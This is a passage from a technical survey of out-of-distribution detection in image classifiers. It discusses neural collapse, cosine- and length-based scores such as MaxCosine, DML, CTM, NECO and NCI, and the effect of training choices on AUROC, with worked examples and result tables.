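Here θ is the angle to the nearest weight vector, and all weight vectors have length 1. With ten classes and a feature of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives a confidence of 99.96%, a cosine of 0.5 gives 98.0% and the chance value of 0.07 gives 40.5%. Halving the length at a cosine of 0.5 lowers the confidence to 70.2%. The formula assumes that the feature has a cosine of −1/(C − 1) with every other weight vector. If the weight vectors sum to zero, so do the feature's cosines with them, and the assumption holds exactly only when the cosine with the nearest weight vector is 1. At lower cosines, the formula overstates confidence.

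The most direct evidence comes from the ResNet-18 networks that Pearce and colleagues trained on five image collections. For most training images, the largest cosine between the raw, uncentred features and a class weight vector was close to 1. Outliers tended to have a lower largest cosine and shorter feature vectors.

They also looked for the selective effect in a far larger set of inputs. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and then drew 2²⁷ random patterns (about 134 million) from the 2⁸¹ possible. The patterns that received the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable parts of that digit. When they made the network deeper in another experiment, accuracy levelled off quickly but AUROC kept rising, which fits the idea that each added layer filters out more of the information that isn't needed for classification.

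This makes it plausible that outliers end up off-axis, but the mechanism has a limit. The layers filter out only what does not help to tell the training classes apart. If boots differ from shirts and bags by a few strokes that a digit also has, the layers keep those strokes, and the digit may not end up off-axis.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) build on the idea of a selective effect in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They propose that detectors based on the largest logit work almost entirely by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, a unit that responds to dog snouts stays inactive when no snout is present. An unfamiliar object leaves many such units inactive, so each logit is a sum with fewer positive terms.

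To check this, they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four. On average, about 10 units had activations above 1 for images of the six known classes, compared with about 6 for images of the four unknown classes. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the known classes formed clusters away from the centre, while the unknown ones were mostly in the middle.

In a larger experiment, Dietterich and Guyer traced the drop in the logit to particular units. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and used seven others, including cats, cars and bottles, as outliers. They then copied each test image of a familiar kind and blurred only the object in the copy. If blurring lowered a unit's activation on average, they took the unit to be responding to the presence of something in the object, and if blurring raised it, to an absence.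 Each unit also has a positive or negative weight for a given class, so the units fall into four groups.

For each outlier, they then compared every unit's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution on familiar images of that class. In the outlier with the lowest score, units that detect a presence and have a positive weight accounted for 6.23 of the total shortfall of 7.53. Units that detect an absence and have a negative weight added 1.11, and the other two groups together added 0.18. Across all 857 outliers, presence units with positive weights produced almost all the variation in the score.

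The outliers that were hardest to detect in the same data were exceptions, because those presence units contributed *more* in them than in an average familiar image. A cat, for example, can set off many of the units that a network uses for dogs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024), which sorts unknown classes by their distance from the training classes in a tree of labels, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classes very similar to familiar ones tend to receive confident wrong labels. The blurring test also leaves the object's outline intact, so units that respond only to the outline would appear unrelated to the object.

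Dietterich and Guyer's evidence concerns logits and the number of active units, so it bears on the angle only indirectly. If every activation fell by the same proportion, the raw feature would get shorter without turning. Centring changes this. Write a collapsed training feature as μ_G + m, where m is its centred part, and suppose that μ_G is perpendicular to m. If all activations fall to a fraction t of their usual value, the centred feature becomes tm − (1 − t)μ_G, and its cosine with m is

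t|m| / √(t²|m|² + (1 − t)²|μ_G|²)

Suppose a class has its collapsed features at (3, 1, 1) and the global mean μ_G is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3). Cutting every activation by 30% gives (2.1, 0.7, 0.7), and the cosine between the centred feature and the class weight vector falls from 1 to 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. Subtracting the global mean can therefore turn a weak response into a large angle from the class weight vector. The size of this effect depends on the length of μ_G relative to that of m.

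Features very close to the global mean are harder to interpret. Their centred versions are short, so small changes in the image can greatly change their direction, and some will point along a weight vector by chance. Point C in the earlier three-point example, which had a nearly perfect angle and a tiny length, is an outlier of this kind.

### Outliers perpendicular to the class means

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024), in *NECO*, claim something stronger about direction. They propose that outliers become perpendicular to the training classes as training continues, and add this to the four properties of neural collapse as a fifth:

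NC5: cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

where μ_OOD is the average feature of a set of outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. At intervals during training they measured how far the cosines were from zero, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as outliers. The deviation shrank in both networks and became much smaller in the ViT, which had already learned from the large ImageNet-21K collection. When they fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet-1K, the cosines were small from the start and decreased only slightly.

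This result concerns only the average outlier, which can be perpendicular to a class mean even when individual outliers are not. For example, two outliers at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) average to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a class mean at (1, 0), although the outliers themselves are at 45 and 135 degrees to it. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over to every outlier. They also measured the angle between raw means, whereas NC2 and NC3 concern centred ones. In a ResNet, whose features have no negative entries, two raw means can be exactly perpendicular only if no unit is active in both.

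Their detector, also called NECO, does evaluate single images. It finds the d directions along which training features vary most, projects the new feature h onto the space they span, and computes

NECO = |Ph| / |h|

where P is the projection. A familiar feature should keep most of its length. The average outlier should keep none if it is perpendicular to every class mean, because it is then also perpendicular to the whole space that those means span.

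Full collapse in a ten-class network would leave only nine such directions. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose d, the number of directions kept, separately for each outlier set, taking the value with the lowest FPR95. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best values were 130 against CIFAR-100 and 250 against SVHN, both much larger than collapse predicts. A random direction in 512 dimensions keeps about 13% of its length when projected onto a nine-dimensional space, but 50% in 130 dimensions and 70% in 250. The results depend on d, which a user without sample outliers could not choose this way. For that case, Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the training variance.

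The ratio alone worked poorly with the transformers, so Ben Ammar and colleagues multiplied it by the largest logit. Their results for four ImageNet classifiers, given as average AUROC over five outlier sets, show what each part contributes.

| Network | Largest logit | NECO ratio alone | Ratio × largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Swin V2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| DeiT | 75.9 | 60.1 | 77.4 |
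| ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

The product beats both the ratio and the largest logit in every row, so the projection contains information that the largest logit lacks. But the ratio alone does worse than the largest logit on two of the four networks, and on DeiT it is not much better than guessing. DeiT was trained partly to copy another network's outputs, which Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect hindered its collapse. On ResNet-50, the product still came third among the detectors they compared.

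Outliers that resemble the training classes are again an exception. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO scored 88.6 against SVHN, where softmax confidence scored 77.3, but only 70.3 against CIFAR-10, where softmax confidence scored 75.4. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 resemble many of the CIFAR-100 classes, and their features apparently lie in much the same space.

An outlier can lack familiar features and also have a feature vector perpendicular to the class weight vectors. When the units for known classes respond weakly, activity in other units makes up a larger share of the feature vector, which then lies at a larger angle to the class weight vectors. Outliers can also have large angles by chance, because the feature space has many more dimensions than the classes use. Neither explanation guarantees that a particular outlier will have a large component in those other dimensions.

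### Training with more or less collapse

If collapse in the training data makes outliers easier to recognise, changing the degree of collapse should change detection. Comparisons between finished networks cannot settle this, because the networks differ in other ways too. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that their ViT was more collapsed than their ResNet-18 and better at detection, but it was also more accurate and had been trained on ImageNet-21K, whose labels cover many of the things later used as outliers. Pearce and colleagues' comparison of training methods has the same problem. Their EfficientNet, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five specialised collections, reached an average AUROC of 99.5 with a softmax-based score, compared with 88.4 for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, but the network and the test data differed as well as the pre-training.

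In their 2025 paper *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan varied the strength of collapse. Stronger collapse improved outlier detection, while weaker collapse gave features that transferred better to new classification tasks. This makes sense, since a layer that discards the differences between two dogs of the same class is of little use for a later task that depends on those differences. Their method gets both benefits from one network. A penalty keeps the main layers' features varied for transfer, and an additional block with a fixed simplex ETF makes its own features collapse for detection.

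Feature normalisation is a simpler way to encourage collapse. If training divides each feature by its length before the last layer, the logits depend only on direction, and the gradient with respect to h becomes

(1/|h|) (I − ĥĥᵀ) g

where ĥ = h/|h| and g is the gradient with respect to ĥ. The matrix in brackets removes any part of g along h, so every gradient step is perpendicular to the feature. Training can no longer lower the loss by making features longer and has to turn them towards their weight vectors.

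Haas, Yolland and Rabus tested this in 2023 and, according to Ben Ammar and colleagues, found that normalisation speeds up collapse and that collapsed networks detect outliers better. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cite the same paper for the opposite view, that features close to collapse make outliers harder to separate and that normalisation partly corrects this. The 2023 paper's title links collapse and normalisation with improved detection, which favours the first reading.

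T2FNorm, also from 2023, normalises features during training but not when it scores new images. The network therefore learns to classify by the direction of a feature, and the feature's length remains available as a separate sign that an image is unfamiliar.

LogitNorm, an earlier method, applies the same idea one step later by dividing the whole vector of logits by its length inside the loss. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, a 2025 paper, attributes a fault in LogitNorm to a collapse of the feature space, which harms detectors that rely on features. Its corrected loss makes the scaling depend on distances in feature space, so that it works with a wider range of post-hoc scores. "Collapse" can mean either that each class gathers at one point, which helps an angle score, or that the features lose the dimensions in which outliers could differ, which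 harms the score.

None of these methods trains on outliers. In an ICLR 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues fine-tune a network on its usual images together with a set of auxiliary outliers. They add a loss that explicitly pushes the outliers' features into directions perpendicular to those of the training classes, instead of relying on this to arise as a side effect. The method requires auxiliary outliers, and the loss acts directly only on those. For other kinds of outlier, success depends on how far the earlier layers generalise what they learned.

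### Networks trained on a single kind of image

Unlike CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of images, the training data for many practical classifiers contains only one kind, such as microscope slides or satellite images. Yang and colleagues argue that training on such data removes the dimensions in which an outlier could stand out, so an image from a completely different domain can be mistaken for in-distribution.

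Their argument starts from which properties of an input help reduce the training loss. Every image in a training set of tissue slides has the texture and colouring of a slide, so these properties don't help tell the classes apart. Suppose an input is x = ya + s, where y is the class label (1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the two classes and s is variation unrelated to the label. A linear layer with weight decay can reach its best solution by keeping only the direction a, since any other direction adds to the penalty without helping classification. If an outlier then differs from a familiar input only by a shift perpendicular to a, the two have the same feature.

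To see how close real networks come to this, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, holding out about a third of the classes in each. They measured the effective rank of the features, which is the number of directions that carry the variance. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes. For slides of colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. For photographs of rocks, which vary greatly within each class, it was 308 with five training classes.

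Such low ranks are worrying for an angle score. If features are confined to the space of the weight vectors, a random direction's largest cosine with any weight vector is about 0.65 for six classes and 0.69 for five, compared with well below 0.1 in the full 2,048 dimensions, so the gap between familiar inputs and outliers shrinks even if the familiar inputs are perfectly aligned with their weight vectors.

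Yang and colleagues tested eight post-hoc scores, including NCI, which combines the angle to the predicted class's weight vector with the feature's length. Out-of-domain outliers came from the usual far-OOD image sets and chest X-rays, and in-domain outliers came from the held-out classes. Their FPR95 follows the OpenOOD v1.5 convention and measures how often familiar images are wrongly flagged, so the table lists it as "false alarms". All figures are averages for NCI over the eight collections.

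| Network | Out-of-domain false alarms | Out-of-domain AUROC | In-domain false alarms | In-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.8% | 83.7 | 76.5% | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | 28.1% | 90.0 | 71.3% | 74.8 |
| DINOv2 | 43.4% | 82.5 | 73.4% | 70.5 |
| DINOv2 with teacher | 41.4% | 82.9 | 68.4% | 72.8 |

Without the teacher, NCI had to reject nearly half of familiar images to catch 95% of outliers from clearly different domains. Its out-of-domain AUROC on ResNet-50 was still higher than that of softmax confidence, at 81.0. On held-out classes from the same domain, NCI had the lowest AUROC of the eight scores, and softmax confidence did better, at 73.0.

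The "teacher" rows show results for Yang and colleagues' remedy. The teacher is a frozen copy of DINOv2, a model trained on many kinds of image without class labels. For each training image, they take the teacher's feature and remove the directions that separate the class means. They then train the classifier to predict both the class and the direction of the remainder, which reflects things such as style and texture. After training they discard the teacher and the extra output, so the finished network needs no extra computation. The average effective rank rose on seven of the eight collections, including from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon slides.

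On satellite images they also varied the weight of this extra task. NCI's out-of-domain false alarms fell from 57.0% without the teacher to 26.9%, 14.2% and 7.5% at weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and were 7.6% at a weight of 2.0. This gradual drop is good evidence that the training objective and not just the scoring rule limits how well the angle can identify outliers. The extra task helped much less for networks that themselves started from DINOv2, perhaps because they had little left to learn from the teacher.

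The teacher's features show why a classifier needs both kinds of information. When Yang and colleagues scored images by their distance from the training classes in the frozen teacher's feature space, the AUROC was 99.6 for out-of-domain outliers but only 62.3 for held-out classes. The teacher, DINOv2, easily separates satellite images from tissue slides, but it has not learned which differences between slides matter.

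Yang and colleagues call full neural collapse catastrophic for detection, which seems to contradict Harun and colleagues' finding that stronger collapse helps, but Yang and colleagues' own measurements support a milder claim. Even in networks trained without the teacher, outliers had more of their length outside the main feature directions than familiar images did in 38 of 40 training splits, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared. Detection can also fail for reasons other than low rank. With the DINOv2 networks, NCI's out-of-domain false alarm rate was 11% on colon slides and 77% on rocks, although ResNet-50 had kept the most directions on rocks. The rock collection had only about 1,200 training images, and ResNet-50 classified only two thirds of its test images correctly, so poorly learned classes may explain the high rate on rocks better than lost dimensions do.

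## Separating angle from length in the largest logit

The largest logit, often called MaxLogit, is a simple outlier score because it tends to be larger for familiar inputs. But it depends on both the feature vector's length and its angle to the class weight vector, so a long feature can score high even when it is poorly aligned with that weight vector. Researchers have tried to separate the two either by retraining the network with a last layer that ignores length or by scoring angle and length separately in an ordinary network.

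### A last layer that ignores length

In an early version of the retraining approach, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, replaced the logit of class c with

s cos θ_c, where cos θ_c = w_c·h / (|w_c| |h|)

They trained the network with the usual cross-entropy loss and used the largest cosine, without s, as the outlier score.

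The scale s is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With ten fully collapsed classes, the correct cosine is 1 and the others are −1/9, and an unscaled softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 25%. With 100 classes it would be 2.7%. A scale of 16 raises the ten-class figure to almost exactly 100%. Face-recognition systems had already used similar losses, mostly with a fixed s. Techapanurak and colleagues instead computed it from each feature:

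s = exp(BN(w_s·h + b_s))

The network learns w_s and b_s along with its other weights. BN is batch normalisation, which standardises a value using its average and spread over a batch of inputs. Since s multiplies every cosine equally, it affects the probabilities, and hence the training, but not the predicted class or the outlier score.

For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, detection AUROC rose from 79.8 with softmax confidence in a standard network to 97.5. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it rose from 94.4 to 99.5. Classification accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification if this loss matters.

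The cosine explains only part of the improvement. Techapanurak and colleagues tested variants of the Wide ResNet against shrunken images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet:

| Last layer | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, softmax confidence | 89.2 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary logits times a predicted scale | 95.7 | 88.7 |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 32 | 96.5 | 89.0 |
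| Cosine, scale fixed at 64 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Same, no weight decay on the last layer | 97.7 | 95.8 |

Predicting a scale for ordinary logits already gives well over half of the total gain on both datasets. It also removes the need to tune a fixed scale, whose best value differs between the two.

Techapanurak and colleagues could not explain why the method worked so well. In two-dimensional maps of the features, each class was less compact than in a standard network, but outliers overlapped less with the classes. This fits poorly with the idea that more compact classes make outliers easier to detect, although such maps distort distances.

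Two later papers also found that cosine training helps. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) found that a scaled cosine beat ordinary softmax training on CIFAR-10. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee found that cosine training makes length itself a useful signal. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the feature lengths of SVHN images overlapped heavily with those of CIFAR-10 images, but after cosine training they overlapped very little. When Noh and colleagues blended images from the two datasets, features became shorter as the share of SVHN increased.

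Their theoretical explanation is weaker evidence than the measurements. They write the cosine as a fraction with |h| in the denominator, and the class probability as a fraction with the probability that the input is familiar in the denominator. They then infer that the two denominators are proportional, but this doesn't follow even if the fractions are proportional. Their detector divides the feature's length by a measure of its distance from the training classes, so it uses the length that Techapanurak and colleagues had discarded.

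### MaxCosine and MaxNorm

An ordinary network also allows the two parts to be scored separately. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defined

MaxCosine = max_c cos(h, w_c)

MaxNorm = |h|

If biases are zero and all weight vectors have the same length, MaxLogit is proportional to the product of these two scores. Both scores use the feature without subtracting the global mean.

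Zhang and Xiang compared the two scores by training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 with different last layers and losses, then averaging AUROC over six far-OOD sets. Focal loss gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly, while centre loss adds a penalty on each feature's squared distance from its class mean. DML, in the last column, is their recombination of the two scores.

| Last layer | Loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit | DML |
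|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 81.8 | 56.9 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary | Focal | 81.5 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary | Centre | 79.0 | 64.9 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 84.1 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Cosine | Focal | 90.9 | 69.9 | 83.4 | 89.4 |
| Cosine | Centre | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 |

In the three networks with ordinary last layers, the cosine alone did about as well as the full logit or slightly better, while length alone performed close to chance. Zhang and Xiang conclude that MaxLogit's performance comes mainly from the cosine and that including length reduces it. The table strongly supports the first claim for these networks, but the evidence for the second is weaker because removing length gained at most 1.3 points and made no difference with centre loss.

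DML does not discard length but gives it a separate weight:

DML = λ MaxCosine + MaxNorm

Zhang and Xiang first divide each part by its sum over familiar data, then choose λ using images of random noise. Adding the parts can catch outliers that multiplying them misses. In the earlier three-point example, suppose we divide both parts by the familiar point's values and set λ = 20. The familiar point then scores 21.0, the long, off-axis outlier 18.0, and the short, well-aligned outlier 20.2.

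The gains were modest. On CIFAR-100, DML raised AUROC from 81.0 to 82.3 but raised FPR95 from 73.1% to 74.0%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 86.6 to 87.3 and lowered FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7%.

Changing the training made more difference. Zhang and Xiang measured how tightly each class's features cluster (NC1) and how well the class means match the weight vectors (NC3). Among eight networks with cosine last layers, those with tighter clusters tended to have better MaxNorm results, and those with closer matching tended to have better MaxCosine results. The link between matching and MaxCosine does not appear in the three networks with ordinary last layers, where the one trained with centre loss had the closest match but the lowest MaxCosine result.

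DML+ therefore takes MaxCosine from a network trained with focal loss and MaxNorm from another trained with centre loss, both with cosine last layers, and adds them with λ = 1. It reached 91.6 on CIFAR-100 and 98.0 on CIFAR-10. In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight outlier sets, Zhang and Xiang got 97.1 with DML+ and 91.6 by averaging the logits of two ordinary networks, so using two networks does not by itself explain the improvement. DML+ also beat MaxLogit and DML in three of four near-OOD tests. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, for example, it scored 91.4, compared with 84.7 for MaxLogit and 87.9 for DML. The exception was the reverse case, where it scored 76.7, compared with 76.9 for MaxLogit and 77.8 for DML.

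### Class Typical Matching

A weight vector is only one possible reference direction for a class. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed using the class mean instead. Their score, Class Typical Matching (CTM), is

CTM = max_c cos(h, μ_c)

Like MaxCosine, this score does not depend on the feature's length, which had been observed to be large for some outliers. It also does not depend on the biases or the lengths of the weight vectors, which can make an outlier look in-distribution if it falls in a class where they are large.

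Nguyen and colleagues justify the score with an argument about influence. Take a typical feature of class k and change the last layer's weights so that the network becomes less certain about it. If a new feature resembles the typical one, the network should also become less certain about the new feature. They measure uncertainty by how close the softmax probabilities p are to a uniform distribution, and influence by the cosine between the two gradients with respect to the weights. For a feature h, this gradient is the product of p − u and h, where u gives every class the probability 1/C. The cosine between two such gradients therefore splits into a cosine between probabilities and a cosine between features. If the typical feature is μ_k and the network is certain of its class, the influence is

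K = (p_k − 1/C) / (√(1 − 1/C) √(|p|² − 1/C)) · cos(μ_k, h)

The first factor is positive when k is the predicted class, so for a given p, a smaller angle means more influence. But the factor varies between inputs. With ten classes, it is 1 if the predicted class has a probability of 50% and the other nine split the rest equally, but 0.67 if two classes have 50% each. CTM drops this factor, so it can rank inputs differently from the influence measure. The argument also does not show that outliers have low influence, which has to be tested empirically.

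Nguyen and colleagues compared class means with weight vectors directly, calling the weight-vector version CW. These are average AUROC values over six outlier sets:

| Network | Training data | Unmodified network | Weight vectors (CW) | Class means (CTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 87.0 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
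| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 89.1 |

Class means did much better than weight vectors on CIFAR-100. Under neural collapse, a weight vector points in the same direction as the centred class mean, so imperfect collapse could explain part of the gap. But neither score subtracts the global mean, so the two would differ even under full collapse. In the earlier example of three collapsed classes, a typical feature of the first class, (3, 1, 1), has a cosine of 1 with its class mean but only 0.49 with the weight vector (2, −1, −1). An unusual feature at (5, 0, 0) has cosines of 0.90 and 0.82. CTM correctly ranks the typical feature higher, while CW ranks the unusual one higher. Centring gives both features a cosine of 1 with the weight vector, so the unusual one no longer ranks higher, but the score still cannot separate them. The CIFAR-100 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how centred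 weight-vector scores would do.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, CTM's FPR95 was 15.4 points lower than that of a detector based on distance to stored training features. The advantage depended on the network. With the smaller MobileNetV2, CTM had the lowest FPR95 of the five scores compared (52.8%), but its AUROC of 84.4 was below the 85.8 of ODIN, which slightly alters each image before computing softmax confidence.

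A later benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier uses the name CTM for the cosine with the weight vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues call CW. The benchmark's "CTM" results are therefore evidence about weight vectors, not class means.

### Does length help on ImageNet?

Zhang and Xiang based their low opinion of length on networks trained on CIFAR-100, but length did better in their ImageNet experiments. MaxNorm, from the network trained with centre loss, averaged 92.4 with an FPR95 of 30.5%, while MaxCosine, from the network trained with focal loss, averaged 91.1 with an FPR95 of 43.3%. MaxNorm did better on iNaturalist and two collections of scenes, and worse only on Textures (85.2 against 94.4). DML+, which adds the two scores, averaged 93.2. However, both networks had cosine last layers, and centre loss is the training that makes length informative, so ordinary ImageNet networks may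 behave differently.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared scores on two ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They used CTM as originally defined, with class means. Scale, the last method in the table, multiplies each feature by a factor before computing a score from the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
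|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| CTM | 89.5 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 95.2 |
| Scale | 82.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 |

Scale was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Rescaling a feature changes its length but not its direction, so the ImageNet result suggests that a suitably adjusted length helps there. It is weaker evidence about the original length, and the methods also differ in other ways. CTM ignores length, yet it beat MaxLogit by 5.6 points on far-OOD inputs, though it lost by 0.8 points on near-OOD ones.

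One reason for the mixed results is that feature length varies a great deal among familiar images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured feature lengths in ImageNet networks and found large differences both within and between classes. They also found that outliers do not always have shorter features. Earlier reports that they do came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Müller and Hein mainly studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the training features. In some networks, short features had small distances whether or not the images were familiar, so images of a single colour, which often have short features, could be mistaken for familiar ones. Dividing every feature by its length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks.

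The features of near-OOD images can also have ordinary lengths. *GEODE* (2026) reports that the feature lengths of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images overlap in a ResNet-18 with standard training, with a gap of 0.32 between the two distributions. Its training method widened the gap to 1.04 by pushing outlier features towards a target length that depends on their angle to the class means.

Feature length thus helps detection in some networks and causes errors in others, and detectors such as NCI still include a length term. Zhang and Xiang found that outliers had shorter features than test images on average, and regarded this as a guarantee that MaxNorm works. But a difference in averages does not determine how often an outlier ranks below a familiar input.

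### Why higher scores need not improve detection

Wang and Xiao study this problem for methods that pull every new feature towards a class region before scoring it. If familiar features lie near their classes, this might raise the scores of familiar inputs more than those of outliers. AUROC measures how often a familiar input scores above an outlier, so higher scores alone are not enough to improve it.

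Any change to the scores affects AUROC only through pairs that change order. A pair is corrected if the outlier scored higher before the change and the familiar input scores higher after it. It is spoiled if the reverse happens. If there are no ties,

change in AUROC = share of corrected pairs − share of spoiled pairs

Suppose five familiar inputs score 95, 90, 66, 64 and 50, and two outliers score 60 and 52. The familiar input scores higher in eight of the ten pairs, so AUROC is 80%. An adjustment raises the familiar inputs to 115, 110, 68, 66 and 54, and the outliers to 70 and 53. Familiar inputs gain 9.6 on average and outliers 5.5, but AUROC falls to 70%. The outlier at 70 now scores above the familiar inputs at 68 and 66, which misorders two pairs, while the familiar input at 54 now scores above the outlier at 53, which corrects one. The largest gains went to familiar inputs that already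 ranked above both outliers, so those gains had no effect on AUROC.

The same identity applies to length. In Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 network with ordinary cross-entropy training, switching from MaxCosine to MaxLogit lowered AUROC by 0.8 points. Apart from ties, the share of pairs newly misordered by the switch was therefore 0.8 percentage points larger than the share it corrected.

For small changes, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch order. Let M be a familiar input's score minus an outlier's, and let U be the rate at which this difference changes as an adjustment η grows from zero. For sufficiently smooth scores, Wang and Xiao prove that

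d(AUROC)/dη = p_M(0) · E[U | M = 0]

where p_M(0) is the density of pairs with equal scores and the second term is the average of U among those pairs. The average over all pairs can have the opposite sign.

To test the pull towards classes, Wang and Xiao divided each feature by its length and used five training features per class as anchors. A feature's affinity to a class is a bell-shaped function of its distance to each of the class's anchors, averaged over those anchors. The feature starts at rest and accelerates over the unit sphere towards regions of high affinity. Its score is the highest affinity to any class that it reaches along the way, so the score is never lower than its highest affinity at the starting point.

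Wang and Xiao compared pulling the feature toward all candidate classes with pulling it toward only the class that currently has the highest affinity. The second rule matches the score more closely, because other classes can no longer pull the feature away from the class that determines the score. They chose five steps for this rule using part of the ImageNet-1K validation data, then tested it on the rest and, with the same number of steps, on three other benchmarks, each with its own classifier and anchors.

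| Benchmark | No motion | Pull from all classes | Pull from winning class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, held-out images | 71.8 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

The winning-class rule improved AUROC on ImageNet-1K and reduced it on the other three benchmarks. The rule spoiled more pairs than it corrected in each of the nine runs on those three benchmarks. In one CIFAR-10 run, it corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%. The winning class stayed the same in all 20,205 cases that Wang and Xiao checked, so features drifting to the wrong class did not cause the reductions. The pull from all classes helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though it matches the score less well.

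A separate test supports the focus on close pairs. Wang and Xiao moved features slightly away from their nearest class mean and measured how much each score fell. Averaged over all pairs, scores fell more for outliers than for familiar inputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, yet mean AUROC dropped slightly on each. Among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the average difference between the two drops had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs, including runs on two ImageNet-1K networks. A developer could check this difference before adopting an adjustment, but would need sample outliers.

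The transfer experiment does not rule out other step sizes or better starting scores, and the starting score on ImageNet-1K was weak. On validation images, the affinity without motion scored 73.2, compared with 84.8 for softmax confidence. Giving every class a bell curve of the same width raised it to 87.1, and replacing each class's anchors with their average direction raised it to 90.2. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so this version ranks inputs exactly as the cosine with the average direction does. Averaging 12 training features per class instead of five raised it to 91.2, without moving any feature.

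## NCI: scoring by the angle to the predicted class's weight vector

Zhang and Xiang's DML adds an angle score to a length score, but it measures the angle from the origin. Liu and Qin's detector NCI, first posted in 2023 and published at CVPR in 2025, measures the angle from the global mean of the features. Its score also depends on the length of the class weight vector, and it uses the sum of a feature's activations instead of the feature's ordinary length.

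### The angle during training

The theorem behind NCI applies only to training features in the limit of long training. To check whether new images behave similarly after an ordinary amount of training, Liu and Qin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They tracked the average cosine between centred features and the weight vector of the predicted class. CIFAR-10 images had a higher average than SVHN images throughout training, including the first 50 epochs, before the first cut in the learning rate, when the features were probably still far from collapsed.

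Closer alignment on average does not guarantee better detection than softmax confidence. On OpenOOD's pretrained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, NCI had an AUROC of 90.80 against SVHN, compared with 91.46 for softmax confidence. On a DenseNet trained on the same data, NCI scored 98.67 and softmax confidence 93.30. NCI's score differed by almost eight points between the two networks, while the score for softmax confidence differed by about two.

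NCI can detect OOD inputs better when the network is trained with feature normalisation. When Liu and Qin applied NCI to a ResNet-18 trained with T2FNorm's feature normalisation, the average AUROC rose from 88.79 to 92.72 on near-OOD sets and from 91.30 to 97.56 on far-OOD sets.

### The algorithm

NCI needs one pass through the training data and then a few operations per image.

1. Run the training images through the network and store the global mean μ_G.
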